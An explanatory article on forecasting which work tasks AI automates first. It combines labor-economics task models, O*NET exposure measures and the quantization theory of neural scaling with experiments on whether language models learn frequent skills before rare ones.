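# Forecasting Which Work Tasks AI Automates First: Scaling, Skill Frequency and Exposure Measures

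## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what it means to forecast automation

Forecasts of which work tasks artificial intelligence (AI) will automate first draw on two fields that developed mostly separately. Labor economists break jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do more cheaply than a person. Machine-learning researchers study scaling, which means training a neural network with more parameters, data and computation, and ask what the larger network can do that the smaller one could not. According to one theory of scaling, larger networks add skills in order of how often those skills are needed in the training data. If the same order applied to work, tasks whose skills are common in the data would be automated first, and a forecaster could use the data to predict at least part of the order of automation.

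### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Moving an object and doing a calculation are both tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and technology usually changes the bundle piece by piece. In its review of automation forecasts, the research group Epoch AI gives the example of secretaries, an occupation that still exists even though technology has dramatically changed its tasks.

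The approach goes back to the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who took a "machine's-eye" view of work in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* and asked which tasks a computer could perform. A computer executes stored instructions, so it can do a task if somebody can write down in advance what to do in every contingency. They called such tasks routine. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check were not, because nobody could state the rules that people follow when they do these things. The term is a little misleading, since a task can be dull, frequent and easy for any adult and still count as nonroutine.

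From this they predicted that computers would replace workers in record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, would make workers more productive in medical diagnosis, legal writing and management, and would do little either way for janitors and truck drivers. For all but that last group, a single production function carries the argument:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is labor in routine tasks, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is labor in nonroutine tasks, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labor and computers enter as a sum, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. Pay for routine work therefore falls as computing gets cheaper. Nonroutine labor multiplies that sum, so each hour of it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them.

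To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined task ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Department of Labor handbook, with data on who held which jobs between 1960 and 1998. From the 1970s on, routine labor fell and nonroutine analytic and interactive labor rose, and these shifts were concentrated in the industries that were computerizing fastest. The model could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, so counting only job titles would have missed it.

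The paper said that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and a footnote set neural networks aside because they had played little part so far. Neural networks learn from examples and need no written rules, and Epoch AI notes that tasks once rated nonroutine have since become easier to automate. For example, software now routinely reads handwritten checks. Whether someone can write down a task's rules is therefore a poor guide to what current AI will do next, and forecasters need another way to rank tasks. One candidate is how often a skill is needed in the training data.

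### Who does the task

Firms may still use workers for a task that a machine can do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which builds on the 2003 paper, models production as a range of tasks that firms assign to either labor or capital, which includes software. The choice depends on the cost per unit of output. For labor, this is the hourly wage divided by a worker's hourly output, and for capital, it is the machine's hourly rental price divided by its hourly output.

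Suppose an accounts office pays its clerks 30 dollars an hour and can rent software for 10 dollars an hour. A clerk enters 20 invoices an hour, at 1.50 dollars each, and the software enters 50, at 20 cents each, so the office automates invoice entry. A clerk also settles five disputed invoices an hour, at 6 dollars each, while the software settles only one, at 10 dollars, so the office leaves disputes to its clerks even though the software can settle them. If the rental price falls to 5 dollars an hour, the software settles a dispute for 5 dollars, and the office automates that task too, although the software has not improved.

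In the same example, automation can raise or lower the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of the clerk's task the displacement effect. A productivity effect works against it, because the office saves money, can charge less and do more business, and so needs more of the work people still do. The office saves 1.30 dollars of every 1.50 it used to pay a clerk for invoice entry, but only 1 dollar of every 6 for disputes. Automating disputes displaces as much labor per dollar of former wages but saves much less, because the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that this kind of automation can reduce total labor demand. They also describe a reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, and report that about half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations whose titles or tasks had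 changed.

Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange tasks from $N-1$ to $N$ in increasing order of labor's advantage over capital. Capital can do every task up to a point $I$, and only people can do the rest. In the simplest case, labor's share of income equals $N-I$, the length of the range that only people can do. Automation raises $I$ and shortens this range, while new tasks raise $N$ and lengthen it. This result assumes that capital is cheaper than labor wherever it can do the task. The assumption is reasonable for studying wages, but it hides much of the difficulty of forecasting because, unlike in the accounts office, capital in the model takes over a task as soon as it can do it.

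### What O*NET contains and what it lacks

Applying this to a whole economy requires a list of tasks. Most researchers take theirs from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O*NET. The list is in O*NET's *Task Statements* file, which has 18,838 rows in the August 2026 release, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation.

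O*NET's entry for *Data Entry Keyers* lists nine tasks, each with an importance score out of 100. Locating and correcting data entry errors scores 96. Compiling, sorting and verifying data before entry scores 93, and storing completed documents scores 85. Resolving garbled messages using cryptographic procedures scores lowest, at 60. The entry also includes ratings of general work activities and survey answers about working conditions. In the survey, 88 percent of respondents said that being exact was extremely important in the job, and 84 percent said this about repeating the same tasks.

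O*NET also divides tasks into core and supplemental. A core task needs an average importance rating of at least 3 on a five-point scale, and at least 67 percent of respondents must consider it relevant to their job. For data entry keyers, reading source documents and entering the data is a supplemental task, even though it might seem to be the whole job. Its importance score is 88 out of 100, so it must have missed the relevance threshold, perhaps because the task description still refers to tapes and disks. The best-known exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation AI could do or speed up, give supplemental tasks half the weight of core ones, so entering data counts half as much as putting documents away.

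A more important gap is task duration. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) has fields for the importance, relevance and frequency of each task, with frequency in seven bins from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but none for how long the task takes. Frequency alone does not show whether an hourly phone call or a monthly report fills more of a working week. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the time each task fills. They asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, combined its answers with the frequency ratings, and required each occupation's tasks to add up to a normal working day. By the usual weighting, AI could help massage therapists with 44 percent of their tasks, chiefly treatment plans, records and referrals, but those tasks filled only 16 percent of their working time. Weighting tasks by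 time changed 11 of the 25 occupations that the usual method ranks as most exposed. The time shares are estimates that rest partly on a language model's judgment, but the size of the shift suggests that the choice of weights can decide which jobs top the list.

O*NET also doesn't record automation task by task. Its closest measure is a single question about how automated the whole job is. Among data entry keyers, 21 percent of respondents called their job highly automated, 51 percent moderately, 15 percent slightly and 11 percent not at all. The entry doesn't show whether software reads the source documents or only checks the totals. The ratings also go out of date. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release refreshed task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations with data from workers or occupational experts.

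### Five things a forecast can be about

Capability, exposure, adoption, automation and job loss are easy to confuse, but a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, one task of data entry keyers is entering data from source documents. An AI system has the capability if it can do this task to some standard in a test. Exposure is a score for how much of the task AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

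Some researchers use "exposure" to mean how much people use AI for a task. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) measures a task's exposure by its share of the queries that people send to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses both meanings and calls them theoretical and observed exposure. Even observed exposure is an indirect measure, because it comes from matching AI conversations to occupational tasks or activities and does not show whether anyone in the occupation held those conversations at work.

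Adoption means that people actually use AI for the task on the job. It can be automation, where the machine enters the data instead of the keyer, or augmentation, where the keyer still enters it but works faster or better with the machine's help. Epoch AI adds deskilling, where the task remains but takes less skill, and says that much of the literature does not carefully separate these outcomes.

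As in the accounts office example, whether automation leads to job loss depends on how much the firm saves, what it does with the savings, and what other work the keyers have. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. BLS warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or worker replacement, and that the categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation.

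Forecasts of automation can be too low or too high. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. A forecaster who waited for a machine that could do everything a teller does would have missed this change. A forecaster who multiplied exposed tasks by the number of workers would probably overestimate automation. In their review, Putka and colleagues caution that a narrow focus on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations, since doing a job well also involves behavior that task lists leave out, such as adapting to change. Tasks may also depend on one another, so that after one is automated, the rest of the job still depends on a person.

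Most published forecasts give no dates. Epoch AI found that only expert surveys did, while the other methods rated how susceptible tasks were relative to one another. Because these ratings mainly give an order, it is natural to compare them with an order based on how AI systems learn.

### How language models learn

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that uses the most data, the model processes a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is a penalty for giving too low a probability to the token that actually came next, usually calculated as the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training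 adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss. The model learns something about an occupation such as bookkeeping to the extent that this helps it predict text, not from a list of occupations that developers supply.

Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The curve is close to a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If the exponent were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the loss by about a fifth. Power laws can also describe how common things are. In many collections of text, the tenth most frequent word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most frequent one, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as often, so a few words make up much of the text and a long tail of rare words makes up the rest.

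Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns discrete skills in order from the most to the least frequently used, and that a power law in those frequencies produces the power law in loss. A skill in this sense is one piece of knowledge or procedure inside a network, much smaller than what economists mean by the word. A loss curve is an average over all tokens, so it shows that a larger model predicts better but not what it has newly learned to do. A theory of the order in which networks learn skills would fill that gap.

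Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers choose the problems and what to reward, so a model can become good at a skill that is rare in ordinary text, provided that the results can be scored. Which skills come first therefore depends on these choices as well as on how often each skill appears in text.

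The first question is whether the order in which scaling adds skills predicts the order in which firms automate tasks. The second is how accurate earlier forecasts have been, now that there is some evidence of where people use AI and which jobs have changed. Most of those forecasts rated the tasks themselves and did not use training data.

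## The quantization model: skills learned in order of frequency

To predict what comes after "2534 + 7261 =", a language model has to be able to add, and to continue a conversation between two physicists it has to know some physics. Michaud and colleagues use examples like these to argue that, because many kinds of knowledge and computation go into producing text, a model that predicts text well must have acquired many of them. Their quantization model is a theory of the order in which a network acquires them and how that order produces a smooth loss curve.

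### What the model assumes

Michaud and colleagues call the skills in their model quanta. A skill might be a fact, an algorithm, or something as small as knowing how to continue a numbered list. The network has either learned a skill or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned. The name comes from Max Planck's energy quanta and is unrelated to the more common use of "quantization" in machine learning, which means storing a network's numbers at low precision.

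Some skills reduce the loss more than others, so there is a best order in which to learn them. The model assumes that well-trained networks follow this order and that a larger training run gets further down the same list. A network with 1,000 skills then has the same 100 skills as a much smaller network, plus 900 others. The last assumption is that use frequencies follow a power law:

$$p_k = A\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

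Here $p_k$ is the use frequency of the $k$-th skill on the list, the share of training tokens on which that skill improves the prediction. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and the constant $A$ makes them add up to 1.

Michaud and colleagues also simplify by assuming that each token depends on at most one skill. They call such tokens monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. They also assume that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount, from $b$ to $c$, on each token where it helps.

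The most frequent skills come first because they lower the average loss the most. Learning skill $k$ lowers it by $(b-c)\,p_k$, so a skill that helps on one token in a hundred lowers it a hundred times as much as one that helps on one token in ten thousand. A network with room for only $n$ skills therefore has the lowest loss if it holds the $n$ most frequent ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also averages the corrections from all the tokens in a batch, so a skill that many tokens need gets a stronger push. And as the dataset grows, it contains enough examples of a common skill well before it contains enough of a rare one.

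Strictly, the order depends on a skill's frequency multiplied by the reduction in loss each time it is used. Frequency alone sets the order only because the quantization model assumes that this reduction is the same for every skill. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which rarer skills reduce the loss more. Before the network learns skill $k$, its loss on the tokens that need the skill is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the fraction of all tokens that need it. This is the loss of a model that knows only how common each token is. After the network learns the skill, its loss on those tokens is zero. The loss curve is still close to a power law, with an extra logarithmic term. The order also hardly changes, because $-p_k \log p_k$ falls as skills get rarer, except perhaps among skills that more than a third of all tokens need.

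### From skills to scaling laws

Once a network has learned the first $n$ skills, tokens that need one of them have loss $c$ and all other tokens have loss $b$. The average loss is

$$L_n = c\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = c + (b-c)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx c + \frac{(b-c)A}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. The floor $c$ remains however many skills the network learns. Everything above it is the reducible loss, which is simply the share of tokens whose skill the network still lacks, multiplied by $b-c$. It falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

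The number of skills a network learns depends on its resources. If each skill takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ skills, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, $\tau$, to learn a skill. A dataset of $D$ tokens contains about $D\,p_k$ examples of skill $k$, so the network learns the skill once

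$$D \ge \frac{\tau}{p_k}$$

The data needed to learn a skill is therefore inversely proportional to its frequency. This step matters most for forecasting. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict future capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Putting the power law for $p_k$ into the inequality gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the reducible loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

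When training passes over the data only once, the number of training steps, rather than the information in the dataset, may limit how many skills the model learns. If the steps needed to learn a skill also grow as $1/p_k$, the scaling exponents for steps and data are the same.

The exponent for data is always smaller than the one for parameters. Each new skill takes the same number of parameters as the last, but it is rarer, so learning it requires more data. If the measured parameter exponent is $\alpha_N$, the data exponent should be $\alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, a prediction one can check without knowing what the skills are. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier scaling studies and found the published values too messy to support or contradict it.

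### A worked example

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and that a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. The constant $A$ is then about 0.38, and the first thousand skills look like this:

| Rank of skill | Use frequency | Tokens of data needed | Tokens whose skill is still missing once the network has learned this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 2,600 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 83,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.038% | 2.6 million | 7.6% |
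| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 83 million | 2.4% |

With 2.6 million tokens, the network learns 100 skills. Ten times the data multiplies the number of skills by $10^{1/1.5}$, or about 4.6, to about 464. The share of tokens whose skill is missing falls from 7.6 to about 3.6 percent, so the reducible loss drops to 0.46 of its earlier value. If data were plentiful and the developer instead used ten times as many parameters, the network would have 1,000 skills and the reducible loss would drop to 0.32 of its value at 100 skills. Reaching 1,000 skills by adding only data would take about 32 times as many tokens.

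The value 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy but is too high for language models. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.08 in one family of these models. At that value, a model trained on ten times the data would learn more than eight times as many skills, but its reducible loss would fall by only 16 percent. Skill frequencies fall so slowly that most of the loss comes from a very long tail of rare skills.

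### When parameters and data are both scarce

In the derivations above, either parameters or data run short, never both. Michaud and colleagues listed this as a weakness, since in practice developers can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. Michaud returned to the problem in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, describe it, the essay makes the number of skills a function of both resources. With unlimited data, it is proportional to $N$, and with unlimited parameters, it is proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Xu and colleagues join the two limits in one formula:

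$$n = \left(\frac{s}{N} + \frac{t}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{-1}$$

The constants $s$ and $t$ come from fitting the data. The larger term dominates, so more data helps little when the network is too small to use it.

The standard formula for loss, the Chinchilla law, adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, so it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text that the models read repeatedly, and found that larger models gained more from extra data. The skill-based formula's typical error was less than half that of the Chinchilla law, although it has one fewer constant to fit. A version with an extra constant for how sharply the loss shifts between being limited by parameters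 and being limited by data fit even better. This is decent evidence for the shape of the loss surface at small scale, but which skills the models had learned can't be inferred from a good fit to total loss.

### Hutter's learning-curve theory

The argument about data is older than the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, wanted to explain why the error of large networks falls with data as a power law with a small exponent, usually well below one half. Standard models with a fixed number of parameters give exponents of one half or one. He looked for the simplest learner that could do otherwise, and settled on one that only memorizes. It keeps a table of every item it has seen and the item's label, such as a word and its category, and it makes an error only when an item is new. If item $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples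 is

$$\mathbb{E}_n = \sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n$$

The factor $(1-\theta_i)^n$ is the probability that the item has not appeared so far, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that it comes next. When the $\theta_i$ follow a power law with exponent $\alpha+1$, the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues later derived for scaling with data. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially instead. In Hutter's account, the power law in the learning curve thus comes from the distribution of the data.

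Hutter tried this on the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well. He called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" but thought it captured a true reason for the scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues describe it as probably the closest earlier work to theirs. In Hutter's model, a learner needs to see an item only once to learn it, so luck plays a large part in which rare items it has seen. Requiring many examples per skill makes the curve steadier. Michaud and colleagues also added the argument about parameters and applied the theory to real networks.

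Power laws can also arise without memorization. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studied artificial languages generated by grammars, whose rules combine small units into larger ones. In text classification, the frequencies of the rules controlled the power law's exponent, much as in Hutter's model. But in next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining, the hierarchical structure of the language alone set the exponent. A network could still learn common rules before rare ones in that case. However, if the result carries over to real text, we can't infer the frequencies of skills from a loss curve, although the quantization model implies that we could.

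### The sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions, to test whether a real network behaves as the model predicts. The dataset consists of 500 sparse parity puzzles. In each, the network receives 100 random bits and must work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, without being given their positions. Parity suits this test because knowing only two of the three bits is no better than guessing. Each puzzle has its own three bits, and the input includes 500 control bits, one of which is on to indicate the current puzzle. Puzzle $i$ comes up with probability proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the first puzzle is about 25 times as common as the tenth.

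The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. The loss on any one puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the networks solved the puzzles roughly in order from most to least frequent. For each puzzle, the networks failed below a rough threshold of data or network size and succeeded above it.

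The exponents matched the theory less well. The time to learn a puzzle grew as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of the predicted $p^{-1}$, so a puzzle ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of ten. The measured exponent for training steps was 0.45, but the theory predicted 0.29. The faster learning of rare puzzles explains only part of this gap, because using 0.81 in the derivation gives about 0.35. Having only 500 puzzles may explain some of the rest, since the loss falls faster than a power law once few remain to be learned.

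The measured exponent for parameters was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large, perhaps because a wider network is also easier to train. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they measured each network at its lowest test loss, before it had learned all the puzzles it eventually would. When they included the puzzles learned later, the number of skills grew with data about as predicted.

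Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) tested the order more directly in a later paper, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 two-bit parity puzzles, all equally complex on paper, and compared how often each puzzle appeared with when the network learned it. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network always learned more frequent puzzles first. Two more runs from different starting weights gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two with the frequencies reassigned among the puzzles gave −0.71 and −0.63. Frequency strongly predicted the order, but it left a good deal unexplained even among puzzles of the same nominal complexity.

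In a separate set of 504 linked puzzles, Minniti and colleagues measured parameter exponents within 6 percent of the theory's predictions. The data exponents, which they measured on a larger set, were 10 to 27 percent off and depended heavily on which stretch of the run they fitted. In one case, the predicted exponent was 0.17, but fitting the earlier half of the stretch gave 0.19 and fitting the later half gave 0.11. Both experiments therefore support the learning order better than the exponents. A forecaster doesn't need accurate exponents to predict the order of skills, but does need them to predict how much more data the next skill will take.

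### Sudden gains under a smooth average

Even if each skill arrives all at once, the loss curve has no visible steps, because each step is tiny compared with the total. In the worked example, learning the hundredth skill cuts the loss from $b$ to $c$ on the tokens that need it. Those tokens are only 0.038 percent of the data, so the reducible loss falls by about half a percent. In general, the $n$-th skill removes a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining reducible loss. Hundreds of such drops, at different times, add up to a smooth curve. On the 64 puzzles of Minniti and colleagues, the fall in average loss took about 23 times as long as the median fall on a single puzzle.

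To predict what the next model will be able to do, a forecaster would therefore need the list of skills and the network's place on it, as well as the loss curve.

Many predictions probably need more than one skill, and Michaud and colleagues call these polygenic. Minniti and colleagues built a simple example by joining two parities with a NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. A network that can compute neither parity has a loss of at least about 0.81 bits. If it can compute one, the best possible loss is 0.5 bits, because that parity is false half the time, which settles the answer, and the rest of the time the answer is equally likely to be true or false. With both parities, the loss can reach zero. On one such puzzle, the network learned one parity around step 750, and its loss stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps before falling to almost zero as it learned the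 other.

The number and spacing of the skills a benchmark tests would then determine how performance on it improves. Performance jumps if those skills are close together on the list and rises gradually if they are far apart, even though the model learns each one suddenly.

### Difficulty as well as frequency

The NAND puzzle also shows where frequency ordering breaks down. The network learned an easy input, a single bit, before a harder one, the parity of three bits, even though only one puzzle used the single bit and eight used the parity.

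Minniti and colleagues derive a rule for such cases from gradient descent. In one training step, the network moves towards skill $q$ by roughly $\eta\,p_q s_q$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_q$ is the frequency of the skill, and $s_q$ is the average progress that comes from an example that needs it. If the skill takes a total progress of $d_q$, the time to learn it is

$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q} \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

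The conditional complexity $\kappa_q$ is how hard skill $q$ is to learn given what the network already knows. The network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to conditional complexity. If all the complexities are equal, it learns skills in order of frequency. Computing $x^8$, for example, may be hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square a number, so the network learns squaring first even if every example asks for $x^8$.

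Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, derive a similar data condition, in which a skill is learnable once $D \ge T_k/p_k$, where the number of examples needed, $T_k$, can differ between skills. They use this kind of reasoning to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation also learns from less text.

Networks can learn a skill before its natural prerequisite if the skill appears often enough in the training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of puzzles in which the answer to a "parent" puzzle was one of the inputs to a "child" puzzle. The networks learned the child first in none of 96 cases when it appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, in 7 cases when it appeared twice as often, and in 73 when it appeared five times as often. With enough examples, they learned the harder puzzle directly. Changing the mix of training data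 can therefore change the order in which skills are learned, even if the skills themselves stay the same.

Minniti and colleagues then moved from puzzles to a task closer to language. They trained a small network to turn digits into English number names, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They separated what it learned into units by tracking which predictions improved together during training. The units it learned later tended to be rarer, although the method did not require this.

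Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns is discrete. Language models' predictions of most tokens they examined improved at several scales, and they concede that a gradual process might explain this more simply than a combination of many sudden ones. Parity puzzles can't settle the matter because a network can't partly solve them. If real skills develop gradually, frequent ones could still develop faster than rare ones, but there would be no definite amount of data at which a network acquires a skill.

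## Do language models learn common skills first?

The designer of a parity dataset knows how often each puzzle comes up, but nobody has a list of the skills behind a language model's predictions, let alone their frequencies. Researchers have therefore either tried to extract the skills from a trained model or studied things whose frequency they could set or count, such as planted puzzles, words and facts.

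### Extracting skills from a trained model

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to identify the skills of a small language model from Pythia, a family of open models with public training text. They took about 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and computed a gradient for each, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect that prediction. They reasoned that predictions relying on the same skill should depend on the same parameters, and so have gradients that point in similar directions. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by this similarity, and many of the clusters made sense. One contained line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, so the model had presumably learned to track line length.

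A cluster's size roughly indicates how often its skill comes up. Ranked by size, the clusters roughly followed a power law about as steep as the scaling exponent implied, though Michaud and colleagues called this finding tentative. The sizes depend partly on how many clusters the analyst chooses. The tokens could reveal only skills that a very small model already had. Because the clustering used a finished model, it could not show when the model had learned each skill.

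### Planting tasks in the training text

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, avoided these problems by inventing skills for the models to learn. They trained models of about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the design and training code of OLMo, a family of open language models. They added short puzzles that the text was very unlikely to contain already.

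The puzzles used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model was given two of these tokens and had to predict which of two arbitrary words came next, depending on whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant true. In the addition task, the model had to predict a third token, whose number was the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reached 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. Half never appeared in training, so a model could get those right only if it had learned the numbering.

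Huang and colleagues varied how often the puzzles appeared, from about 1 in 130 to about 1 in 40 million. Within a training run, the models learned more frequent tasks first. Two kinds of arithmetic that occur naturally in the text, such as completing "x + y =", fitted the same order. Larger models learned rarer puzzles that smaller ones failed on. In the addition task, only larger models that frequently saw the puzzle went beyond memorizing and solved unseen examples.

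This is the strongest evidence that frequency affects the order of learning in realistic pretraining. The versions of the comparison task differed only in how often they appeared, so only frequency can explain why the models learned some and not others. However, the abstract mentions tasks of varying complexity, while the OLMo runs controlled only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The puzzles are also only three tokens long, and the largest model is small by current standards.

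The experiments also showed that learning depends on how examples are spaced as well as how many there are. Huang and colleagues gave some models the same total number of puzzles but varied the spacing, from one puzzle in every batch of training text to 100 puzzles together once every 100 batches. Models did worse as the gaps widened. In a simplified version of the experiment, small networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on common tasks. Larger networks kept more of it and could build on it the next time. In the OLMo models, training on ordinary text pushed the parameters of a 20-million-parameter model in directions that interfered with the puzzle, but had almost no such effect in a model with a billion parameters.

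### Counting words and facts

Other studies looked at what models learn from ordinary, unmodified text. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (June 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded its loss on individual test-set tokens during training. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, fell over a fairly short stretch and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the midpoint of the fall the token's learning time. In the cases they compared, runs with different random starting points learned the same token at about the same time, so the learning order depends more on the text than on chance.

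On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and this held across the whole range of frequencies. It also learned tokens earlier when it could predict them from a few preceding words than when it needed hundreds. It learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and general knowledge, and finally those from explicit reasoning, question answering and code.

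This pattern fits frequency ordering, but the test is indirect because the frequency of a token is not the frequency of the skill needed to predict it. Predicting a common word such as "not" may require rare knowledge in one sentence and simple grammar in another. Rare words, long contexts and specialist subjects also tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues reported each separately, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from frequency alone.

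Facts are closer to skills than single words are. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo on 1,197 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, in each of 12 languages. They repeated the questions at many points in its training. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer.

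The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 41 billion training tokens, had reached 0.95 after 125 billion, and was 0.93 at the end of training. In English, the model answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and improved little over the remaining 1.5 trillion.

Frequency predicts individual facts less well than these correlations suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues also predicted that the model would know a fact if its count was above a cut-off, chosen separately for each language. In English, these predictions were right 82 percent of the time. But the model knew roughly 80 percent of the English facts, so guessing that it knew every one would have been right almost as often. In Catalan, the predictions were right only 63 percent of the time, and the model knew 384 facts that fell below the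 cut-off, almost a third of the total. The researchers attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This happened mainly with certain kinds of facts involving names, which often look alike in the two languages.

### Why a rarer skill can come first

Frequency is only part of what makes a skill worth learning. In their simplified experiment, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks, each made up of many features, where a feature is a direction in the input that helps to predict the answer. They proved that a network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ with the highest utility:

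$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its $j$-th feature, or how much of the answer that feature accounts for. A task is complex if its strengths fall slowly as $j$ increases, because the network then needs many features to do it well.

Suppose one task makes up 10 percent of the data and another 1 percent, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. A network with room for three features learns only features of the common task. A network with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature, because its utility is higher than that of the common task's fourth. A larger network can therefore start learning a rare task before it has learned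 every feature of a common one, so the order applies to parts of tasks more than to whole tasks.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of complexity by training a network on artificial arithmetic problems that took one to ten operations to solve. Problems of each length were equally common, but the network learned the shortest first and the longest last.

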